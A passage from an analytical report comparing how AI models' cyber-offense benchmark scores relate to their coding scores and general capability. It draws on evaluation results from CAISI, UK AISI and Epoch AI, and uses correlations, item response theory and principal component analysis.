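Software horizons also depend heavily on which software tasks are measured. Faisal describes an analysis of internal Google DeepMind and OpenAI data by the investor Ramez Naam, who estimated 80% horizons of about 9 and 16 minutes on real tasks at the two companies. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher. A cyber horizon could therefore be shorter than METR's software horizon but longer than a horizon for everyday engineering work.

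### How much a match in doubling times proves

Errors in recorded task times affect estimates of growth rates less than estimates of models' horizons. If every cyber task takes people twice as long as recorded, every model's horizon doubles, and the trend line moves up without getting steeper. Consistent with this, ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

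An error that grows with task length is more serious. For example, if elite teams have a bigger advantage on harder puzzles, the recorded time might rise by only 74% when an ordinary expert's time doubles. A true doubling time of 4.2 months would then be measured as 5.25 months, and a cyber trend as fast as the software trend would look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test for a similar bias in METR's data, where stronger workers may have done the harder tasks.

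Changing the tasks can also change the measured rate. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That drop of about a month is twice the difference between AISI's doubling times of 4.7 months for cyber and 4.2 for software. At AISI's rates, the ratio of the software horizon to the cyber horizon would double about every 39 months, so it would have grown by a factor of about 1.3 between late 2024 and February 2026. That is far too small to detect when the interval for one model's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

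Even identical doubling times might not mean equal progress in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If cyber tasks also have a range where difficulty hardly rises, and models reached it later than they did on software, cyber horizons would have grown quickly at a time when software horizons had become harder to extend. The two doubling times could then agree by coincidence.

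The evidence does support the looser claim that both horizons have doubled roughly every four to six months since 2024, with software probably growing a little faster. These results would be hard to reconcile with either ability having stalled while the other grew quickly.

But the rough match is only weak evidence of a special link between hacking and programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, and reports similar exponential trends at very different levels. Peters attributes the resemblance between the cyber and software trends to industry-wide causes, such as larger models, better training methods and more computation spent on each answer. METR's "software" suite also contains some cybersecurity tasks, which would make the two trends somewhat more alike.

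## Whether the same models lead on both

Cyber and coding ability can grow at similar rates without the same models leading on both. CAISI's assessments are the best source for checking which models lead, because CAISI runs American and Chinese models with the same basic scaffold and gives every model the same budget on a given test.

### One rating from many tests

CAISI combines its results with item response theory (IRT), a method that psychologists developed for exams. Students differ in ability and questions differ in difficulty, and IRT estimates both from the record of who answered what correctly. CAISI treats models as the students and tasks as the questions. In its version, a model succeeds at a task with probability

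p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / [1 + e^(−(θ − δ))]

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. The odds of success are e^(θ − δ), so one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every task, easy or hard.

CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of success. In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI (2026) rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 999. The 261-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(261/400), or about 4.5. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed 82% of the time on a task where Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time, and 33% of the time on one where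 Opus 4.6 succeeds 10% of the time.

This is a one-parameter model, meaning that tasks differ only in difficulty. It has no separate abilities for cyber and coding, so the model with the higher θ has the better chance on every task of either kind. If that were exactly true, the same models would lead on every test, apart from chance. The overall rating therefore can't be evidence that they do, because CAISI's formula assumes it. (CAISI chose the formula for its simplicity and because it predicts results well.)

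In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a second rating to the cyber tests alone. Points on the two scales aren't comparable, but a new model can be matched to an older one on each scale. The individual scores make it easier to see whether cyber and coding tests rank models alike.

### Seven models from early 2026

The May and July results together cover seven models on three tests, and four of those models on a fourth. CTF-Archive-Diamond is CAISI's set of 285 difficult CTF tasks from a training platform at Arizona State University. The figures are percentages, and CAISI published only whole numbers for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini.

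| Model | CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | ExploitBench (cyber) | PortBench (coding) | SWE-bench Verified (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5 | 40.7 | 78.0 | 81.0 |
| Mythos Preview | 65.6 | 57.2 | 80.1 | 89.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 48.4 | 38.1 | 60.7 | 87.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 46 | – | 60 | 79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3 | 21.4 | 41.7 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32 | – | 43.8 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32 | – | 41 | 73 |

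Take the CTF tasks and PortBench first. The average scores are 47.7 and 57.9. GPT-5.5 is 22.8 points above the first average and 20.1 above the second, so it contributes 22.8 × 20.1 = 459 to the top of the Pearson formula. Doing this for all seven models gives 1,477. The squared deviations add up to 1,407 for the CTF tasks and 1,656 for PortBench, and so

r = 1,477 / √(1,407 × 1,656) = 0.97

Fisher's 95% interval is 0.79 to 0.995. Even its lower end is a strong correlation.

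When SWE-bench Verified is the coding test, the correlation falls to 0.75, with an interval from about 0 to 0.96. Most of the difference comes from GPT-5.5, which has the highest CTF score but is third on SWE-bench Verified, behind Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. The rank correlations are much closer, at 0.90 for PortBench and 0.88 for SWE-bench Verified, because ranks don't reflect how far apart the scores are.

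A straight line fitted to the seven points can be used to predict a model's CTF score from its coding score. The line based on PortBench predicts every CTF score to within about 6 points. The line based on SWE-bench Verified predicts a CTF score of 50% for GPT-5.5, which is about 21 points too low. Larger errors should be expected for new models, since each line was fitted to the same models it predicts, but the difference in accuracy between the two coding tests is large.

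Release dates can't explain the 0.97 correlation. Two scores can correlate just because both rise over time, but all seven models came out in the first half of 2026, and the newest, GLM-5.2, scores near the bottom on both tests.

Model size and developer are harder to rule out as explanations for the correlation. GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, which may explain its low scores on both tests. Three of the seven models come from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, so their scores may not be independent. If each of the four developers counted as one observation, a correlation of 0.97 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to nearly 1.

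DeepSeek's CTF score is also partly estimated. CAISI ran the model on only some of the tasks and used IRT for the rest. If that estimate drew on DeepSeek's results in other subjects, it would pull the cyber score toward what the coding scores predict. This matters little, because leaving DeepSeek out changes the correlation by less than 0.01.

A bigger limitation is that the seven models fall into three tiers. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview score 66–71% on the CTF tasks and 78–80% on PortBench. The two Opus models score 46–48% and 60–61%, and the other three score 32–39% and 41–44%. Nearly all of the correlation comes from the differences between tiers. In the top tier, GPT-5.5 leads on the CTF tasks and Mythos Preview on PortBench. In the bottom tier, GLM-5.2 has the best CTF score and DeepSeek the best PortBench score. With standard errors of 3 to 5 points, chance could explain each of these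 reversals. PortBench scores therefore place the models in the right tiers for CTF ability but can't be used to identify the leader within a tier.

### Whether cyber tests agree with one another

If cyber skill is distinct from coding skill, results on two cyber tests should agree more closely with each other than with results on a coding test, but in CAISI's data they don't.

PortBench correlates more closely with the CTF tasks (0.97) than with SWE-bench Verified, the other coding test (0.82). ExploitBench has results for only four of the models. Among those, it correlates at 0.78 with the CTF tasks, 0.90 with PortBench and 0.88 with SWE-bench Verified. Four models are far too few to tell these figures apart (the interval for 0.78 runs from −0.72 to 0.99), but there is no sign that the cyber tests correlate more with each other than with the coding tests, as they would if cyber were a separate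 skill.

Comparisons between individual models are more informative here than the correlations, because each score rests on many tasks. Mythos Preview beats GPT-5.5 by 16.5 points on ExploitBench, more than ten times the standard error of the difference, and is also clearly ahead on SWE-bench Verified, by 8.6 points. On the CTF tasks and PortBench, the differences between the two models are small enough to be due to chance. The two cyber tests therefore give different results for this pair, and each roughly matches one of the coding tests.

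One possible reason is the token budget, which was twice as large for the CTF tasks and PortBench as for SWE-bench Verified. A model that makes good use of extra tokens would gain on both the CTF tasks and PortBench. Nobody has rerun the four tests with matched budgets to check.

An older evaluation, published by CAISI in December 2025, covered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and six other models. It used two cyber tests: Cybench, a set of CTF challenges, and CVE-Bench, which is built from publicly catalogued vulnerabilities.

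| Model | CVE-Bench (cyber) | Cybench (cyber) | SWE-bench Verified (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 63.0 |
| Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 25.4 |

Models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing test, correlate at 0.88 with their scores on CVE-Bench and at 0.74 with their scores on Cybench. The two cyber tests correlate with each other at 0.80. On these figures, a model's bug-fixing score predicted its CVE-Bench score at least as well as its Cybench score did.

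These correlations are less reliable than the ones from 2026. DeepSeek R1 is the oldest model in the table and scores worst on all three tests, so it raises every correlation. Without it, SWE-bench Verified still correlates at 0.85 with CVE-Bench, but its correlation with Cybench drops to 0.45, and the correlation between the two cyber tests drops to 0.68. The conclusion about cyber tests still holds, since 0.68 is still between the other two correlations, but the claim that coding scores predict CTF scores has less support.

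Most of the disagreement between the rankings comes from OpenAI's two models, GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss, which do much better on Cybench than their other results would suggest. GPT-5 beats Opus 4 by 27 points on Cybench but scores slightly below it on both of the other tests. gpt-oss scores slightly above Opus 4 on Cybench but trails it by 24 points on each of the others. Similarly, in 2026 GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 22 points on CTF tasks but by less than 3 on ExploitBench. OpenAI's models may be especially good at CTF puzzles, in a way that carries over only partly to exploiting known flaws in real software. Two tables can't establish that, but they do give reason to doubt that any one model is best at all cyber tasks.

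The gap between two models can be just as uneven across benchmarks. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 14 points higher than DeepSeek V3.1 on CVE-Bench and 1 point higher on SWE-bench Verified, and the two tied on Cybench.

### How far Chinese open-weight models trail

Chinese models have generally been behind on both skills. When CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in 2025, it found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber. That fits the idea that the same models lead on both. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, fits it less well.

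GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on CAISI's cyber rating but scored 41.7% to Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, a coding benchmark. By this comparison, GLM-5.2 is better at hacking than its programming would suggest. It was also closer to the American frontier on cyber than on CAISI's overall rating. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, which put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on cyber. Overall, it performed about as well as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it about six months behind. The overall rating doesn't measure coding alone, since it also covers science, mathematics and cyber itself.

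Z.ai, by contrast, placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in its own coding results, which would make the model's coding more advanced than its cyber ability. CAISI disagreed, citing the model's result on PortBench, an unpublished test. Whether GLM-5.2's cyber ability is ahead of or behind its coding therefore depends on which coding results are used. PortBench deserves more weight because Z.ai could not have trained on it and CAISI ran it on every model in the same way, but it is only one test, of one kind of programming.

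UK AISI tested the same two Chinese models on cyber alone for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 self-contained tasks across four difficulty levels. It also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

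For each model, the table gives the gap in release dates between it and the older American model that it performed most like.

| Model | Overall (CAISI) | Self-contained cyber tasks (AISI) | Cyber range (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 6 months (GPT-5.2) | 4 months (Opus 4.6) | just under 7 months (Opus 4.5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months (GPT-5) | 5 months (Opus 4.5) | more than 7 months (below Sonnet 4.5) |

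AISI independently found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks at all four levels of difficulty, which makes CAISI's cyber rating more believable. But GLM-5.2's advantage in cyber disappeared on the range, where it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

UK AISI can't tell from the runs whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. If it couldn't sustain a long plan, it would probably also do worse on long programming jobs, and PortBench may partly measure the same weakness. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It also cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber tests, so the comparison with coding depends entirely on CAISI's figures.

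The gap on cyber was wider earlier. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind. AISI doesn't give matching figures over time for coding, so it's unclear whether the open models were catching up faster on one skill than the other.

### Kimi K3

The clearest apparent exception is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together within a week. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

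The models ranked in a similar order on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most cyber-capable American models averaged step 28.5, and GLM-5.2 averaged step 11. The agreement between the two tests is useful because Kimi K3's cyber rating was based on ExploitBench alone, so it had a wider margin of error than the other models' ratings.

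By contrast, Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts the model's coding results close to those of the best American models. The table below compares three of those coding scores with ExploitBench scores. The institutes did not name the American models behind the 76% average (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), so the ExploitBench scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 come from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier.

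| Model | DeepSWE (coding) | ProgramBench (coding) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | ExploitBench (cyber) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 88.3 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.0 | 70.8 | 83.4 | 40.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 71.9 | 84.6 | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.2 | 63.7 | 82.7 | 21.4 or 24.4 |

GLM-5.2 was tested on ExploitBench twice and scored 3 points higher in the joint assessment than in CAISI's earlier one. Small differences between the two sets of results are therefore unreliable, but Kimi K3's deficits of 6 and 8.5 points are larger than 3 points. If the joint assessment gave every model slightly higher scores, the true deficits are larger still.

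Kimi K3 ranks first of the four on all three coding tests and third on the cyber test. It also beats both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on all nine coding tests listed in Moonshot AI's later model card, *Kimi K3*. It beats the newer GPT-5.6 Sol on seven of those tests and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on three. If coding scores predicted cyber scores model by model, Kimi K3 should have scored at least as high as Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench.

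Kimi K3 may really be strong at programming and mediocre at hacking, perhaps because of how Moonshot trained it. The Decoder raises the possibility of distillation, which is training on another model's output. Alternatively, Moonshot's coding results may overstate the model's general programming ability, and its cyber score may be a fairer guide.

One reason to doubt the coding results is how Moonshot collected them. The company ran Kimi K3 mostly in its own scaffold and took many of its rivals' scores from public leaderboards or from their developers. Such differences can determine which model leads when scores are close. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the launch announcement gives Fable 5 a score of 84.6%, but the model card gives it 88.0%, which reduces Kimi K3's lead from 3.7 points to 0.3. Fable 5 also handed some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, including on 35% of the tasks in one coding test.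 Still, scaffolds probably aren't the main problem, since Kimi K3 scored 67.3% on DeepSWE in the official leaderboard's scaffold, almost the same as in Moonshot's.

The earlier Chinese models' PortBench results are a better reason for doubt. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6. CAISI, whose tests included unpublished ones, found it closer to the much older GPT-5. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-bench Verified, by 16 on the unpublished PortBench and by 14 on the CTF tasks. Similarly, GLM-5.2 is within 2 points of Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 19 behind on PortBench and 17 behind on ExploitBench. For both models, the coding test that the developer could not have seen was a much better guide to the cyber gap than the public one.

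Kimi K3 may follow the same pattern. A PortBench score near 50% would place it between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on coding, as it is on ExploitBench, so it would fit the pattern. It would be a real exception if it scored 70%. The institutes' joint assessment covered only cyber, so it doesn't settle whether K3 is an exception.

The newest open-weight results also cover cyber but not coding. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI assessed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on September 17 and judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Their own tests at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could in April. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 matches the scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models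 are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That is at the upper end of the gap AISI found in July, so open models don't appear to have narrowed the gap further on cyber over the summer.

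## Whether one general ability explains both scores

Cyber and coding tests may rank models in a similar order only because both depend on general ability. If so, a model's math scores would predict its cyber scores almost as well as its coding scores do.

### How closely different benchmarks agree

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between every pair in a set of about fifteen benchmarks, chosen so that each pair had at least five models in common. It sorted the benchmarks into math, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A math test therefore predicts how models will rank on a coding test nearly as well as another coding test would.

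The data has no cyber category, and Epoch AI mentions no cyber test in its description. The medians are still a useful baseline. If cyber is like the other subjects, scores on a cyber test and a coding test should have a rank correlation of around 0.7, even without any special link between hacking and programming. In CAISI's results for seven models from early 2026, the rank correlation between scores on CTF tasks and on each coding test was about 0.9. That is above the baseline, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.46 to 0.99, so the difference could be due to chance.

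The baseline is probably too high because of the shared time trend that Epoch AI warns about. Epoch AI's data on METR's time horizons, for example, runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, another benchmark in the collection, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

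### The main component

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a common way to find out how many separate abilities lie behind a table of correlations, which the table alone doesn't show. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If one component captures nearly all the variation, a single number for each model is almost as informative as all of its benchmark scores.

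The share of variance depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. If k tests have equal spread and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

With four tests, a correlation of 0.9 gives 92.5%, but completely unrelated tests still give 25%.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the benchmark scores behind Epoch's general index. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, such as 0.29 for the coding test Aider polyglot, 0.25 for a set of hard math problems and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. A model that scores high on this component is therefore good at most of what the benchmarks test. But none of the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights is a cyber test.

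The second component was only borderline larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weight to tests in which a model works as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard math. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the "Claudiness" in the title. Hacking is also agent work, so Claude models might be expected to do better on cyber tests. CAISI's results don't clearly fit that, since OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 had the highest scores on CTF tasks, while Claude Mythos Preview led on ExploitBench.

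The dominant component may overstate how much one general ability explains. Many models lacked scores on some tests, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look more one-dimensional than it is. The component may also reflect model size more than ability. Kearns studied thousands of open models and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a stand-in for scale, and that a statistical model separating scale from ability better predicted scores on tests not used to fit it.

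The component's share can also change over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, ran a PCA on four tests of knowledge, math and programming. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. General ability may have become less dominant as companies began to specialize, but with only four models, chance alone could easily produce such a drop.

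### The "deep" and "contingent" explanations

Krakauer borrows a distinction from intelligence research between a general factor that only summarizes test scores statistically and one that is a real capacity causing them. Finding a statistical factor doesn't establish that such a capacity exists. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that differ in this way.

In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, a model has many independent abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. Benchmark scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and companies pay to develop all of them.

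The two explanations make different predictions about cyber:

- *Deep:* a model that improves at programming or math also becomes better at hacking, even if its developer has never trained it on security tasks. A company can't avoid this except by holding back the model as a whole.
- *Contingent:* cyber scores rise only if the developer pays for cyber training. A company that stops paying for it could keep improving its coding product while the model's hacking ability stays flat.

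Correlations can't settle which is right. Suppose that, in the deep world, a model's coding score is G + e₁ and its cyber score is G + e₂, where G is general ability and e₁ and e₂ are independent noise with equal variance. The correlation between the scores is

Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(e)]

In the contingent world, G is replaced by B, the amount that the developer has spent on each skill. A developer with a large B does well on both tests because it paid for both skills. The formula is the same, and the correlation is also the same if B varies as much as G. PCA can't distinguish the two worlds, because it starts from the same correlations. They give different results only when a developer changes its spending on one skill and not the other.

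Epoch AI gives historical examples for both the contingent view and the deep view. AlphaGo, which played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, seems to fit the contingent view. Early language models seem to fit the deep view, because they were trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text and still overtook specialized systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced math. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is also evidence for that view, though such training might generalize well. Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview's cyber skills came from general improvements supports the deep view.

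Epoch AI also proposes finding a benchmark of some unusual skill that models could not have trained on and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. This is hard for outsiders to do because they don't know what was in the training data. The problem is serious for cyber, because CTF puzzles are public and automatically scored, which makes them convenient training material. An unpublished set of puzzles would rule out memorized answers, but not practice on similar puzzles. It may also be that some skills, such as debugging, carry over from programming to hacking, while others, such as controlling a program's memory, need their own training.

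### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Whatever its cause, the common pattern lets Epoch AI combine many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Like CAISI's overall rating, the ECI uses item response theory, but it works with whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

p = 1 / [1 + e^(−α(C − D))]

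where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The slope, which CAISI's formula doesn't have, sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Going from 20% to 80% takes 2.77/α points of capability. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, that is about 13 points, while on the programming test WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it is about 35.

Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the table of scores, without using release dates or the computing power behind each model. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. It finds that the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024.

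If this formula were exactly right, a coding score would be enough to predict a cyber score. Solving it for capability gives

C = D + (1/α) ln[p/(1 − p)]

Suppose a hypothetical coding test has difficulty 145 and slope 0.2, and a hypothetical cyber test has difficulty 155 and slope 0.1. A model that scores 80% on the coding test has a capability of about 152, so its expected cyber score is 42%. If its coding score rises to 90%, its expected cyber score rises to 52%. The two scores always rise together, though not always at the same rate.

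Like CAISI's rating, the index's formula assumes that one general ability explains both scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that one number can't really capture a model's capabilities and says the main reason for using one is simplicity. Only two of the general index's 59 tests, Cybench and ExploitBench, are cyber tests, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

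### An index for cyber alone

Epoch AI calculates separate indices for math, software engineering (SWE) and cyber. For math and SWE, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities using only that subject's benchmarks. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at math as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

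The Cyber ECI needs an extra step because the general index has so few cyber tests. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, it first recalculates the whole index with 34 additional cyber benchmarks, which gives each of them a difficulty and a slope on the common scale. It then re-estimates capabilities from the cyber tests alone. (Epoch AI's June 2026 article counted about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Part of the difference may come from tests with several parts, such as AISI's CTF suite, whose four difficulty levels enter the index separately.)

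The Cyber ECI and the SWE ECI can't show whether cyber and coding ability have grown equally fast, because Epoch AI scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If coding ability had improved enormously between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 and cyber ability only a little, both indices would still go from 130 to 150, because those two models fix the scale. They can, however, show sudden jumps, or a company's models moving from below average to above average in one subject.

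In June, Epoch AI used the Cyber ECI to look for such a jump. It found the leads mentioned earlier, about 7 months for Mythos Preview and 3 for GPT-5.5, by comparing the models with a linear trend since early 2025. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and Anthropic's test of attacks on cryptocurrency contracts. The 7-month lead applies to the version that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April. An earlier version, which some evaluators had tested, was close to GPT-5.5.

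Most of the tests in the index measure exploit development, so the 7-month lead may not extend to discovering vulnerabilities. Epoch AI had only indirect evidence about discovery. Twenty-one organizations reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 than their 2025 average. But Anthropic's program to secure important software had provided up to $100 million of free model use, so more searching could explain much of the increase. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at discovery and that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploitation.

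### Whether the cyber jump was a general jump

If one general ability explains both scores, a model that is months ahead of the trend on cyber should be about as far ahead in general. GPT-5.5 was months ahead on cyber but about a month behind in general. Epoch AI gives it a general ECI of 158.7, while the trend, which rises 14 points a year, was at 160.1 on its release date. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro was about a month ahead in general. This comparison is only suggestive, because the differences are small compared with the uncertainty (GPT-5.5's 90% interval runs from 156.4 to 161.5) and Epoch AI fitted the cyber and general trends to different periods.

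Epoch AI's general data has no score for Mythos Preview. The closest substitute is Claude Fable 5, which was released two months later, on the same day as Mythos 5, and probably shares its underlying model. Fable 5 was half a point above the general trend, or about two weeks ahead. Mythos Preview had a 7-month cyber lead in April, which would have shrunk to about 5 months by June if Anthropic had made no further progress, and Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview. On these figures, most of the jump was specific to cyber.

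However, Fable 5's general score may be too low, because the public product passes some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI also included Fable 5 when fitting the trend line, which pulls the line toward that model.

Anthropic's own data suggests a larger general jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog analysis, estimates from a graph that Anthropic's private version of the index puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161. A gain of that size had previously taken around six months, but these models were only two months apart. That would put Mythos Preview about four months further ahead of the general trend than Opus 4.6 was, which is within the 3-to-13-month interval for its cyber lead. The private index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's technical report on Mythos Preview, warns that the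 private index's values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. The summary also notes that most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score less certain. The cyber jump could therefore have been mostly general or mostly specific to cyber, depending on which index is right.

### Predicting cyber scores from general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reported an early link between general capability and cybersecurity knowledge. It measured the general capability of chat models by the first principal component of their scores on ordinary benchmarks, which explained about 71% of the variance in those scores. This measure had a correlation of −0.86 with results on a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The correlation is negative because the researchers gave higher scores to models that knew less, so more capable models tended to know more.

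Seven months later, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) tried to predict future scores this way. It extrapolated models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and converted the ratings into expected benchmark scores. It forecast that models in a simple scaffold would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench in January 2026.

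Both forecasts for a basic scaffold were too low. In CAISI's December 2025 results, which also used a basic scaffold, the best scores were 66.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 73.5% on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues expected 87% and 66% with the best available scaffolds. The coding forecast was somewhat high, since the best scores were nearly 80% in November 2025 according to the online book chapter *The November Revolution*, but GPT-5 had already passed the cyber forecast with CAISI's basic scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues expected Cybench scores to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026. Mythos Preview had essentially reached the test's maximum that April, according to Epoch AI. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for the new reasoning models and might be too conservative. General ability predicted the direction of both scores,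 but cyber scores rose faster than expected.

Newer data allows a more direct check. The table compares general ECI values from September 2026 with the institutes' cyber and coding results. The CTF column shows results on CAISI's CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks.

| Model | General ECI | CTF tasks (cyber) | ExploitBench (cyber) | PortBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 70.5 | 40.7 | 78.0 |
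| Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 48.4 | 38.1 | 60.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | – | 32.2 | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 46 | – | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 39.3 | 21.4 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 149.3 | 32 | – | 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 | 32 | – | 43.8 |

Across the six models with CTF results, the general ECI correlates at 0.90 with the CTF tasks and 0.92 with PortBench. Neither test is part of the index, so these correlations aren't circular. The CTF tasks and PortBench correlate at 0.96 with each other. Holding the general ECI fixed reduces that to 0.76, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.98. General ability could therefore explain all of the link between the two scores, or a strong link could remain after accounting for it.

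Nearly all of the remaining correlation comes from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. They are a point apart on the general index, but GPT-5.5 leads by 22 points on the CTF tasks and 17 on PortBench. Something other than general ability seems to help GPT-5.5 on both tests. It could be a skill that hacking and programming share, or better use of the large token budget that CAISI allowed on both.

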